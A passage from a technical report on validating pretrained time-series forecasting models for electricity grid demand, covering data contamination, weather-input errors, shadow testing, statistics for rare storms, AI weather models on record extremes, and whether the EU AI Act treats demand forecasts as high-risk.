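This is weak evidence, as Pan and Ezzat acknowledge in noting that market conditions differed. TOTO's lead on the old prices was less than one point on the competition's percentage scale, so a small change could reverse the ranking. Much of the 21% gap also comes from the covariates, since without them TOTO's error on the new prices was only 6% higher than Chronos-2's.

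TabPFN-TS is a useful comparison because its developers trained it on synthetic data, which can't contain the test prices. With covariates, it matched Chronos-2 on the old prices and fell behind on the new ones. If leaked prices had helped Chronos-2 on the old data, its accuracy relative to TabPFN-TS should have fallen on the new data, but it rose.

#### How much a model gains from having the answers

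A difference in a model's accuracy between old and new data can come from contamination, real changes in the world, or both. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, avoided this problem by comparing records from the same years. They used daily rainfall because they could confirm, value by value, which American rain gauges were in the training files of Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2. They compared these gauges with others in the same network.

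Chronos forecast the gauges in its training files slightly less accurately than the others. After adjusting for how hard each record was to forecast, Yang and colleagues concluded that any advantage from having seen a gauge in training was below about 5% to 6% of the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimise. The study was too small to reliably detect an advantage of less than 11.5%.

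A second experiment suggests why the advantage was so small. Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall records to the training data of several models. It took 8 to 80 repetitions before a model forecast those records noticeably better, and one model showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training covered each day of the gauge records only about once.

The results don't show that every model is unaffected by leakage. Rainfall is also more erratic than demand. The comparison gauges had recorded many of the same storms, so the study measured only the extra benefit of training on the exact record. TimesFM also improved after training on near-copies and blends of a record, so indirect leakage is a more serious concern for that model.

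Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain why Chronos-2's errors at TransnetBW were about half the size of a simple rule's. But a difference of a few per cent could decide a close comparison between two good models. Both TransnetBW studies used test data from before or around the release of Chronos-2. European grid load doesn't appear in Amazon's list of training datasets, but an overlap is still possible.

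### Results on data newer than the models

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that tests models only on data from after their release, using 186 energy series from Germany, Finland and the United States. Participants must submit each forecast before any of the values it predicts exist. To produce the initial ranking, the platform's developers replayed 2025 data and included each model only from its release date onward. Chronos-2 came first, and every pretrained model except VisionTS++ ranked above the seasonal baseline, which repeats past values.

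The pretrained models therefore keep their advantage over simple rules on new data. The ranking doesn't include locally trained neural networks or operators' forecasts, so it can't show whether pretrained models would beat those.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, report a less favourable result for 46 series from the Danish grid. Theta, a simple statistical method from 2000, ranked first, although its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. Chronos-2's average error was 11% higher than Theta's. Only 62% to 69% of the actual values fell within the pretrained models' 80% ranges.

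But each Danish series was forecast only once, for the 48 hours from January 1, 2026, so the test covers only New Year's Day and the day after. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also write that developers had published every model before the test period, but Google released TimesFM-3 eight months later.

In the same study, TimesFM did best relative to Chronos on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of TimesFM's training data, even though the test dates were new. An operator has no reason to object to a model's familiarity with a type of data, because the model keeps that advantage in live operation. But such familiarity makes an average score across many fields a poor guide to accuracy on a grid.

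*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested whether pretrained models' advantage over conventional ones shrinks on new data. The models forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic zones, and Nicolaysen fixed the analysis before running the pretrained models. Over 361 days of 2025, the average percentage errors of three pretrained models were 0.95 to 1.35 points lower than those of two conventional models. Over 14 days in October 2026, after all three pretrained models had been released, they were 0.73 to 1.33 points lower. The advantage hardly changed, but 14 days are too few to be confident of that.

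### Forecast weather and reconstructed weather

Many studies give the model weather data that nobody would have had when the forecast was made. The data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with measurements. Researchers use reconstructions because old weather forecasts are hard to find.

Reconstructed weather can make a model look much more accurate than it would be in live operation. Ava Community Energy, a public electricity supplier in California, measured this effect for August 15, 2020, the second day of the state's rotating power outages. When it reran its load model with the actual weather instead of the forecast, the day-ahead error fell by nearly 70%. That was an extreme day, and the effect is probably much smaller on an ordinary one.

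Testing with reconstructed weather can also favour the wrong model, because some models are more sensitive than others to input errors. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared four pretrained models with four locally trained ones on day-ahead load forecasting for California, New England and an unnamed North American utility. Only Chronos-2 and two of the local models, TimesNet and Informer, could use future values of covariates such as temperature.

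The researchers first gave these three models the exact future values of the covariates and then added random noise. At noise level 1, the typical size of the noise equals the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each covariate. The table shows the MAE in megawatts for California, where the covariates were regional temperatures and solar and wind output. Informer, which is not in the table, did worst.

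| Future covariates | TimesNet, locally trained | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 698 | 604 | 567 |
| Exact | 549 | 550 | 479 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 555 | 618 | 523 |
| Noise level 1 | 572 | 733 | 590 |
| Noise level 5 | 846 | 1,267 | 866 |

With exact values for the future covariates, the fine-tuned Chronos-2 had an error 13% lower than TimesNet's. At noise level 1, TimesNet was slightly more accurate, and the ranking reversed in the same way on the other two datasets. Noise increased the error of zero-shot Chronos-2 the most, by 33% at level 1, compared with 4% for TimesNet. Even at level 0.5, zero-shot Chronos-2 had a higher error than it did without future covariates.

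A likely reason is that the model's history paired measured temperatures with load, so it treated the future temperatures as equally accurate. An operator could try replacing the measured temperatures in the history with old forecasts, so that the link the model infers between temperature and load would already allow for forecast errors.

Kaljevic and colleagues drew the noise independently for each hour, but errors in real weather forecasts persist from hour to hour. If a cold front arrives six hours late, the forecast temperatures for all six hours are wrong in the same direction. The table therefore shows that the ranking of models can change, but not how inaccurate a real weather forecast has to be to change it.

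In the TransnetBW comparison, Hertel and colleagues used ERA5 as if it were a perfect weather forecast and called their results an upper bound on operational accuracy. Chronos-2's average error was only 6 MW higher than the local Transformer's. In live operation, weather forecast errors would widen that gap if Chronos-2 is more sensitive to them, but could make Chronos-2 the more accurate model if the Transformer is more sensitive. Repeating the study with archived weather forecasts would show how the gap changes.

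Archived forecasts can mislead if the analyst selects one issued after the decision was made. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) examines this mistake in electricity market data. For wind, each later forecast was more accurate, so the mistake makes a backtest look too good. One vendor's demand forecasts did not always improve with time. The average error for the next day was 751 MW in the forecast labelled 06:00 and 920 MW in the one labelled 00:00, which was also less accurate than the forecast from six hours earlier. Choosing the wrong file can therefore make the score either better or worse.

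### Changes in the grid and in the model

A fair score still goes out of date when the grid changes. CAISO (2018) found that its midday load forecast errors grew as its customers generated more of their own solar power. Solar output varies with the clouds, so two days with the same temperature can have very different loads.

Suppose a new data centre adds a nearly constant 300 MW to a grid overnight. The new load would appear in Chronos-2's input history the next day, so the model could adjust without retraining. But after a month, only 720 of the 8,192 hours in its window would include the data centre. The forecast might stay at the new level or fall back towards the old one. An operator can test this by adding 300 MW to the last week of a saved history and checking whether the forecast rises by about the same amount.

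Batteries are harder to predict because their owners charge them when power is cheap and sell when it is expensive, and a new market rule can change that pattern within days. The benchmarks discussed here don't isolate the effect of data centres or batteries on pretrained forecasters, so the size of either effect is still unknown.

The model can also change if the supplier updates a hosted version. An update that improves the model's average score can make forecasts worse for a particular customer. In the Danish test, TimesFM-3's average error was 4% lower than TimesFM 2.5's, but its error on exchange rates was slightly higher.

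Live scores reveal such a change slowly. The smallest difference between two models that a comparison would detect four times out of five is roughly

2.8 · *s* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of days and *s* measures how much the daily difference varies, allowing for the similarity of neighbouring days. In Nicolaysen's data *s* was about 2.8 percentage points. With corrections for small samples, 361 days were enough to detect a difference of 0.41 points, but 14 days could detect only a difference of 3 points. By the same calculation, detecting one point takes about 70 days. An update that raised the average error from 6% to 7% could therefore go unnoticed for ten weeks, whereas a nightly run on saved inputs would show the next day that something had changed.

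### A fair live test

A test that deals with all these threats has to meet five conditions.

All the test data should come from after the model's release. The release date is a safer cutoff than the supplier's stated end date for the training data, and some suppliers don't state one. Mistral AI, for example, released its Timestral models in October 2026 without disclosing their training data or its end date. Using the release date causes no delay for Chronos-2, which has been public for more than a year, but TimesFM-3 has existed for only three months, so at most three months of data can be used to test it. If the operator fine-tunes a model, the test data also has to start after the last date in the local data used for fine-tuning.

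In a backtest, the model should receive the weather forecasts and meter readings that were available at the time being simulated, without later corrections. An operator that has kept these files can start immediately. Otherwise, it must buy an archive or start saving the files now, and collecting a full set may take a year.

A pretrained model's forecast should be compared with the one the operator actually used, with both issued by the same deadline and measured against the same definition of demand. Beating a simple rule proves little, but the operator's forecast is hard for outsiders to reconstruct from public filings, as the SurgeForecast comparison showed. The New England data in the study by Kaljevic and colleagues includes the operator's own day-ahead forecast as a covariate, so a good score there doesn't show that Chronos-2 could replace that forecast.

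Keeping the current forecast in the test adds no delay, and the operator can also score the average of that forecast and the pretrained model's. In the price study by Pan and Ezzat, the average of Chronos-2 and a specialised price model had an error more than 4% lower than either model alone.

The model version has to stay fixed throughout the test, including the weights, software, settings and length of history. Otherwise the final score combines results from different models, and the operator may never have tested the one it ends up using. Nicolaysen recorded the exact revision of every pretrained model, but one conventional model still gave slightly different results when rerun, and Nicolaysen could not find out why. The rule should therefore allow for small differences between runs. Freezing the version also delays improvements. TimesFM-3 followed TimesFM 2.5 in less than a year, so a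 year-long test of the older model would have ended after the newer one came out.

Finally, the model should run in shadow operation for a full year. Seventy days might confirm a one-point advantage, but only for that season. Chronos-2 ranked first on *TS-Arena* without being tested in spring or summer, because it was released in October. A short trial can also coincide with an unusual period. In one Norwegian zone, the calculated carbon intensity did not change during Nicolaysen's 14-day test, and nearly every model scored an error of zero. Even a full year includes only one Christmas and may not include severe cold.

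A live shadow year automatically meets the first two conditions, so the total delay is about a year plus the time to set up the test. If the new model is better, the operator loses a year of savings. It can recover some of them by using the model for intraday updates, with a tight cap, once the first ten weeks or so have gone well.

Testing later versions can take less time. The operator can run each one on the saved inputs from the shadow year and compare it with the version already in use. The developer may have trained the new version on public load data from that year, so the operator still needs a live test. But if the small effect that Yang and colleagues found also holds for electricity demand, a replay followed by about ten weeks of shadow operation would be a reasonable check for an update. A new type of model should still get a full year of shadow operation.

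## Can a forecaster be validated for weather that almost never happens?

A year of shadow operation may include no severe cold, and most grid operators would have to keep testing for decades to see enough storms to judge a model's accuracy during them.

### How many storms a test needs

Suppose an operator counts a forecast of the evening peak as a serious miss if it is more than 5% too low, and a new forecaster has no serious misses in ten cold spells. That record offers limited reassurance, because a forecaster that seriously missed an average of one cold spell in ten would have a 35% chance of matching it (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

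The same problem arises in small drug trials when no patient suffers the side effect that doctors fear. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula. After *n* independent cases without an event, the highest true rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Cold spells without a serious miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Time needed at three cold spells a winter |
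|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 3 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 years |
| 59 | 5% | 20 years |
| 299 | 1% | 100 years |

A single serious miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Drug researchers can accept a loose limit because they use a pilot study only to decide whether a treatment deserves a larger trial. A grid operator has no larger trial to run before the forecaster faces the next storm.

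Counting hours instead of storms doesn't help. A three-day storm supplies 72 hourly forecasts, but if the model misjudges how homes heat themselves, it will be wrong in nearly all of them. When the errors within a storm have a correlation of *ρ*, *n* hours are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.8, the 72 hours are worth about 1.2.

Researchers often work around the shortage of extreme weather by defining it loosely. In *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026), extreme periods make up between 6.2% and 9.8% of the test hours on five grids, or 23 to 36 days a year. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* flags hours when Texas demand was far from the median of the surrounding month. Its models forecast only the next hour from the previous 24, so their inputs would already show most of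 a cold spell's effect. Results like these show how a model performs on unusual days but provide little evidence of how it would perform on the worst day in twenty years.

### A benchmark that includes Winter Storm Uri

Simeone tested four pretrained forecasters on ERCOT's hourly demand from 2020 to 2024, including the days of Winter Storm Uri. The four were Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt, Salesforce's Moirai-2, and IBM's very small TinyTimeMixer. Simeone compared them with Prophet, a conventional model that many companies use. All the models received only past demand, not temperatures.

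The first column of scores below is for forecasts made from 2,048 hours of history, the longest that Simeone tried. The other columns are for forecasts made from 512 hours, or about three weeks. All the forecasts are for one day ahead.

| Model | MASE, longest history | Coverage of the 90% range | MASE, normal summer | MASE, Uri | MASE, holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2 | 0.307 | 71.0% | 0.378 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
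| Chronos-Bolt | 0.315 | 86.1% | 0.342 | 0.930 | 1.076 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.334 | 95.1% | 0.329 | 0.879 | 0.864 |
| TinyTimeMixer | 0.45 | 100.0% | 0.456 | 1.216 | 1.487 |
| Prophet | 0.61 | 69.7% | 0.653 | 1.498 | 1.224 |

With the longest history, three of the pretrained models had errors 55% to 59% lower than repeating the previous week, which scored 0.749. (Simeone's abstract gives the improvement as 47%, which doesn't match the scores.) SARIMA, a long-established statistical method refitted for each forecast, scored 0.37, not much worse than those three models. With one day of history, only Chronos-Bolt beat repeating the previous week.

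The study's 2,352 forecasts are divided among seven models, eight lengths of history and two horizons, so each score in the first column is based on only 21 forecast days. All the test data are also older than Chronos-2, so its developers could have trained it on some of them.

The three most accurate models differ far more in their ranges than in their average errors. With 512 hours of history, their accuracy did not differ significantly in statistical tests, but Chronos-2's ranges were slightly too wide and Moirai-2's were much too narrow. TinyTimeMixer doesn't produce ranges in this setting, so Simeone made them by adding random noise equal to 10% of the forecast, which explains their perfect coverage.

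During Winter Storm Uri, the pretrained models' errors were 128% to 172% higher than in a normal summer. The errors over the holidays were about as large or larger. Because holidays come every year, an operator can test for those errors.

A more basic problem with the scores for Uri is that ERCOT began cutting customers off early on February 15, 2021, so recorded demand was much lower than what people wanted to use. Suppose that in one hour customers wanted 76,000 MW and the operator cut 20,000 MW, so the meters recorded 56,000 MW. A forecast of 75,000 MW, which was nearly right, would get an error of 19,000 MW, while a forecast of 58,000 MW would get an error of only 2,000 MW. An operator should therefore score the hours before the cuts separately, and compare later forecasts with an estimate of what demand would have been without them. Training data needs the same correction, because a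 model trained on the recorded demand may learn that demand falls in the worst cold.

Simeone also scored "extreme" hours, defined as those with the highest and lowest 5% of demand. In the highest-demand hours, Chronos-2 and Moirai-2 had a MASE of 0.21, better than their overall averages, and Chronos-2's 90% range contained almost every actual value. Simeone therefore recommends Chronos-2 for planning for grid emergencies. But demand in Texas usually peaks on summer afternoons, so most of these hours were probably hot, regular and easy to forecast. The much higher errors during Uri are better evidence of how the models would perform in an emergency, despite the flaw in the recorded demand.

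Demand generally seems harder to forecast in cold weather. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) reports that a combined forecast had a MASE of about 0.84 on days below 15°C and 0.48 on days above 35°C. Every model missed the abrupt start of the heating season, even those given the recorded temperature. The study covers individual households, whose demand varies more than a whole grid's, but the start of the heating season affects many homes at once.

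### Could reserves fall by 63.8%?

Simeone claims that an operator could cut its reserves by 63.8% and still have enough 99.9% of the time. The figure comes from Chronos-Bolt's forecasts for one summer peak period. Simeone compared a fixed reserve of 10% of demand with one sized to reach the forecast's 99.9% quantile. At a demand of 75,000 MW, the reserve would fall from 7,500 MW to about 2,700 MW.

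Chronos-Bolt returns only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so Simeone fitted a normal distribution to them to estimate the 99.9% quantile. That quantile determines the reserve, which therefore depends on an assumption about the shape of the errors. The model contributes only their approximate spread.

The coverage results suggest that this spread was too small. On a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle. If the model's 90% range holds only 86.1% of actual values, it extends only about 1.48 true standard deviations, so the true standard deviation is 11% larger than the model's. The model's 99.9% level is 3.09 of its own standard deviations above the middle, but only 2.78 true ones. The chance of exceeding that level is then 0.27% instead of 0.1%.

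| Actual coverage of the 90% range | Where measured | True risk behind a stated 0.1% | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | As intended | 0.1% | 9 |
| 86.1% | Chronos-Bolt, Texas | 0.27% | 24 |
| 71.0% | Moirai-2, Texas | 2.3% | 205 |
| 62% | Chronos-Bolt, German feeders | 5% | 434 |

The last row uses the coverage that Kaas and colleagues found for the same type of model on local feeders. Even these corrected risks depend on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. The Elliott forecasts were nearly all too low, by several times the usual error, which suggests that large misses are more common than a bell curve implies.

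Simeone derived the 99.9% reliability from the forecast's own distribution and did not measure it against outcomes either. To confirm from outcomes that the risk of a shortfall is below 0.1%, an operator would need 2,995 independent hours without one, and one summer peak period has far fewer.

The calculation also leaves out plant failures, which reserves are meant to cover too. If a 1,350 MW plant failed while the operator held 2,700 MW, the remaining reserve would cover only about 1.5 standard deviations of forecast error, and the chance of a shortfall in that hour would rise to about 6%. In bad weather many plants fail together, as they did in Uri and Elliott. Better forecast ranges may well justify smaller reserves on calm days, but this example doesn't show how much smaller.

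### AI weather models and broken records

An operator that relies on an AI weather model has to worry about how both the forecasting model and the weather model handle rare weather, because the weather model also learned from only about forty years of past weather.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) provides the main evidence for this worry. It compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The test set contains every case in 2020 when a point on the map broke its weather record for that calendar month, including 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

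Over all days combined, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, but HRES was more accurate on the record-breaking cases at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at the short lead times that matter for the day-ahead schedule. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the old record limited their forecasts. Their temperature forecasts for record cold were too warm, and a load model using those temperatures would tend to underestimate heating demand.

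#### The reply from ensemble forecasts

Two teams disputed this in October 2026. They pointed out that the three AI models each give a single forecast and that their training minimises squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 34°C, the average is 35.8°C, so a model that predicts the average perfectly will still be more than four degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 40°C. It is fairer to compare ensembles, which are sets of scenarios that show how likely each outcome is.

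*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every scenario in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the Google model that Santee Cooper is adopting, the share was 9% to 17%. Records also happened 48% more often than ECMWF's ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities were almost exactly right.

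Those figures compare the forecasts with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather, which WeatherNext 2 also learned from. The AI models' advantage is smaller when the forecasts are compared with thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, 50% to 52% of the record temperatures were above every scenario from the AI ensembles, and 62% to 63% were above every scenario from ECMWF's. An operator who planned for the AI models' hottest scenario would have underestimated about half of the local records.

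*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) covers cold and wind as well as heat. On a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's at two days ahead by 18% to 34% for heat records and by 34% to 41% for cold records. For wind records, three of them were 16% to 19% better and the fourth was 29% worse. By ten days ahead, most of the gains had shrunk, and two of the three that had led on wind had fallen behind ECMWF's for winds far beyond the old record.

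These scores combine missed records and false alarms, which have very different consequences for a grid operator. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records at two days came from cases in which no record occurred, so the gain came mostly from avoiding false alarms. The cold results are more encouraging. In the 203 cases of cold far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble. But many of those cases may belong to the same few cold spells, and there were only 28 cases of heat far beyond the record.

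#### What an operator can take from this

Both replies cover a single year, 2022, and most of the "records" in all three studies are milder than the word suggests. For example, an unusually warm night in March can break a monthly record without straining any grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that changing only the reference data can reverse the earlier study's ranking for temperature. For wind, HRES kept its advantage on observed records under every reference they tried.

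*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically corrected single forecasts from AI and physics-based models. It also found that the AI forecasts contained more information about record-breaking events, though the results for wind were mixed. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* examined the storms that hit Britain in February 2020. Both kinds of model tended to underestimate the winds, particularly beyond five to seven days ahead, and the AI models were at least as good as the physics-based ones. For temperature, the case against AI ensembles is now weak. For strong winds, an operator would do well to keep a physics-based forecast too, because a small error near the wind speed at which turbines shut down can mean forecasting full output when there is none, or the reverse.

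A model's performance on one extreme event is a poor guide to how it will perform on others. In a conference presentation, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models forecast the February 2021 winter storm well but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave a few months later.

If an operator scores load forecasts only on days when demand turned out to be extreme, a model that always forecasts too much demand may score best. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The utilities that did best in Winter Storm Elliott had added a fixed allowance to their forecasts, but an operator can't tell from that storm alone whether the allowance was wise or lucky. The operator should choose test days by something known beforehand, such as a forecast low below −10°C, and count false alarms as well as misses.

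### Stress tests on simulated storms

Testers can make up for missing storms by creating artificial ones. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* proposes building each test from a real stretch of data, a named event and a severity that the tester can raise in steps. The tester must be able to combine settings, and each has to be a quantity that a grid engineer would recognise, such as degrees of cooling or the share of meters that stop reporting. This suits pretrained forecasters because even a developer that trained on the original data could not have trained on the altered version.

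Deleting readings from real data is a sound way to test a forecaster on damaged inputs. If the tester removes six hours of readings from a real January week, the forecast can still be checked against the demand that occurred. Simeone removed up to 20% of readings at random, filled the gaps with straight lines and found almost no loss of accuracy. A storm is more likely to cut off readings from a whole area for hours, so an operator should test with long blocks deleted, including the hours just before the forecast.

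*Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) describes how engineers can generate plausible storms with climate models and physics-based weather models. These storms have no measured electricity demand, so engineers have to estimate it with another load model. If that model underestimates resistance heating, a forecaster with the same fault will pass. A thousand simulated storms therefore can't replace the 299 real ones. As with a response test, a failure is a good reason to reject a forecaster, but a pass is only as convincing as the demand estimates used in the test.

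For a locally trained model, the operator can also hold back the worst real storm, train on everything else and test the model on that storm. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* includes Winter Storm Uri in its training data, which may improve the model but rules out the best available test. With a pretrained forecaster, the developer has already decided whether to hold such a storm back.

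### Pooling storms from many grids

Thirty grids with ten cold spells each would supply 300 cases, just enough for the 1% limit. But a large storm crosses many grids at once, as Elliott did. If each storm hit six of the thirty, the 300 cases would come from only 50 storms. If each storm counts as one test, 50 tests without a miss leave a plausible miss rate of up to 5.8%. That is much lower than the 26% limit from one grid's ten cold spells.

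A pooled rate is an average over grids and may not fit any of them. A forecaster could do well in places that heat with gas and badly where heat pumps switch to resistance heating. The operator should therefore pool its storm data with data from grids that have similar heating, building stock and weather.

In April 2024, Dubai received almost twice as much rain in twelve hours as in any earlier storm there in the AI models' training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three AI models still predicted the storm well five days ahead. The analysis suggests that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere, and it found no sign that they had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. In earlier work, some of the same researchers trained a model on data without any strong tropical cyclones, and it could not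 forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could still forecast them there.

If load forecasters learn in a similar way, and homes in Minnesota and Tennessee respond to cold in the same way, a forecaster's accuracy during cold weather in Minnesota may be some evidence of how accurate it would be in Tennessee. Nobody has yet shown that accuracy carries over between regions like this for electricity demand.

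Pooling also requires common definitions. *R²Energy* (2026), a benchmark for wind and solar forecasts, uses the standards of China's weather service to grade rainstorms and heatwaves into three levels. At one of its sites in Shanxi province, solar output peaked below 30% of capacity in rainstorms and above 75% in heatwaves, so an average over all "extreme" days would have mixed the two.

### Recalibrated ranges

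An operator can correct ranges that are too narrow. The most popular method, conformal prediction, works with any model, however opaque. The operator takes past forecasts that were not used in training, subtracts the chosen quantile from actual demand in each case, and sorts the differences. To cover 95% of cases with 99 past forecasts, the operator adds the 95th smallest difference to that quantile in every new forecast.

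*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) explains that with *n* past cases, conformal prediction gives an infinitely wide range for any risk below 1/(*n* + 1), because a finite range would need an error larger than any on record. A 99.9% level therefore needs at least 999 cases, or about eleven winters of evening peaks. With exactly 999, the largest error alone sets the limit, and there is a 5% chance that the true risk of exceeding it is 0.3% or more.

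The guarantee also holds only on average across days. A range could contain 90% of a year's daily peaks and still miss the peaks on the 36 coldest days. The guarantee assumes that the coming day is exchangeable with past days, meaning that their order carries no information. A record cold day after three mild winters doesn't fit that assumption.

To go beyond the largest past error, Pasche and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes how the tail of a distribution continues. They fit a curve to the errors above a high threshold *u*:

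P(error > *y*) ≈ P(error > *u*) · [1 + *ξ*(*y* − *u*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *σ* sets the scale of the tail and *ξ* sets how slowly it fades. In a test on river floods, this method improved on the ordinary one, whose ranges were either infinite or too narrow. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) adds that the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions and as the number of past cases grows very large.

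*ξ* is hard to estimate. Suppose an operator has 1,000 past errors, 50 of them above 1,000 MW, and *σ* is 300 MW. The 99.9% level is about 2,170 MW if *ξ* is close to zero and 2,780 MW if *ξ* is 0.2. It is hard to tell these two values of *ξ* apart with only 50 errors, so Pasche and colleagues recommend using the upper end of the plausible range. That is sensible, but the method still assumes that the worst errors come from the same process as the moderately bad ones. If a grid's heat pumps have never switched to resistance heating all at once, its past errors include no examples of what happens when they do.

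A related method gives more weight to the past cases that most resemble the coming day. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) describes a model that does this and gave more reliable ranges in extreme periods with few past examples, though the method still needs some examples to weight.

### Switching to the fallback outside tested conditions

An operator can also accept that a forecaster has no useful record in rare weather and stop relying on it in those conditions. The operator records the most extreme conditions in which the forecaster has passed its tests, such as the lowest temperature, the fastest overnight temperature drop and the largest share of missing meters. When the conditions expected tomorrow fall outside any of these limits, staff switch to the fallback forecast.

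Falling back on a conventional model may be no better, since conventional models also failed during Winter Storm Elliott. Outside the tested conditions, the operator should plan for the higher of the two models' demand forecasts and add an allowance based on the largest errors in comparable storms, including storms on other grids.

Separate limits for each input can also miss a dangerous combination. In the Dubai storm, wind and humidity were each within their past ranges, and only their combination was unprecedented. A grid operator could set a joint limit for cold and wind, since wind draws heat out of buildings, and another for cold on a public holiday.

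The limits should also account for the history the model receives. The first cold week of autumn may be mild by January's standards, but a model given only the past three weeks of data has no local example of heating demand. A simple extra rule would cover this case by triggering the switch whenever tomorrow is forecast to be several degrees colder than any day in the model's input.

Finally, the switch depends on a weather forecast, which may fail to predict the record. The operator could reduce this risk by using the whole ensemble, for example by switching when four of 64 scenarios pass a limit instead of waiting for the average to pass it. This will cause some false alarms, but they do little harm if the fallback is nearly as accurate on ordinary days. If the rule triggers on fifteen days a year, the operator still benefits from any improvement the new forecaster brings on the other 350.

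## What current rules require, and where they leave gaps

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. The EU has detailed requirements for high-risk AI, but they don't apply yet and will probably not cover demand forecasts. In North America, binding standards require operators to plan from forecasts but not to validate the forecasting model. New York has started collecting information on utilities' use of AI, and Britain relies on voluntary guidance.

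### Does EU law treat a forecast as a safety component?

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity, so whether a forecasting model is high-risk depends largely on the meaning of "safety component".

The EU revised the definition in July 2026 through amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and service efficiency, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

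Suppose a demand forecast is 3,000 MW too low on a freezing evening. The operator starts too few plants, runs out of other options and cuts off customers, who lose their heating. On a wide reading, the forecasting model is a safety component because its failure endangered people, and the definition doesn't require the failure to cause harm directly. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the safety-component route can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. A forecast that helps set reserves also does more than improve efficiency, so Article 6(1a) may not exclude it.

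The narrow reading relies on recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors and fire alarms in data centres. A demand forecast doesn't directly protect anything, and an operator can't run a large grid without one. Recital 7 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), supports this reading because it states that the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category covering electricity and other infrastructure a "narrow gateway".

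#### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk category narrowly. They exclude an AI system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid, because other systems handle the core safety functions. They also exclude an assistant that predicts consumption at transmission, regional or local level.

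A third example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a fault in such a system could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but it still excludes the system because it sees no direct link to potential harm. The wide reading relies on nearly the same chain of events, so the Commission has evidently considered that argument and rejected it.

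The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them in May, before the July amendments, but the original definition already covered components whose failure endangers people, so the change in wording doesn't by itself make the guidelines' examples obsolete. The Commission repeats the examples on its *Critical Infrastructure* help page. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and national authorities will use them as their starting point.

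An operator can therefore reasonably treat an ordinary demand forecasting model as outside the high-risk category for now. The same is probably true of wind and solar models, although the electricity examples don't include them.

#### Where the boundary is less clear

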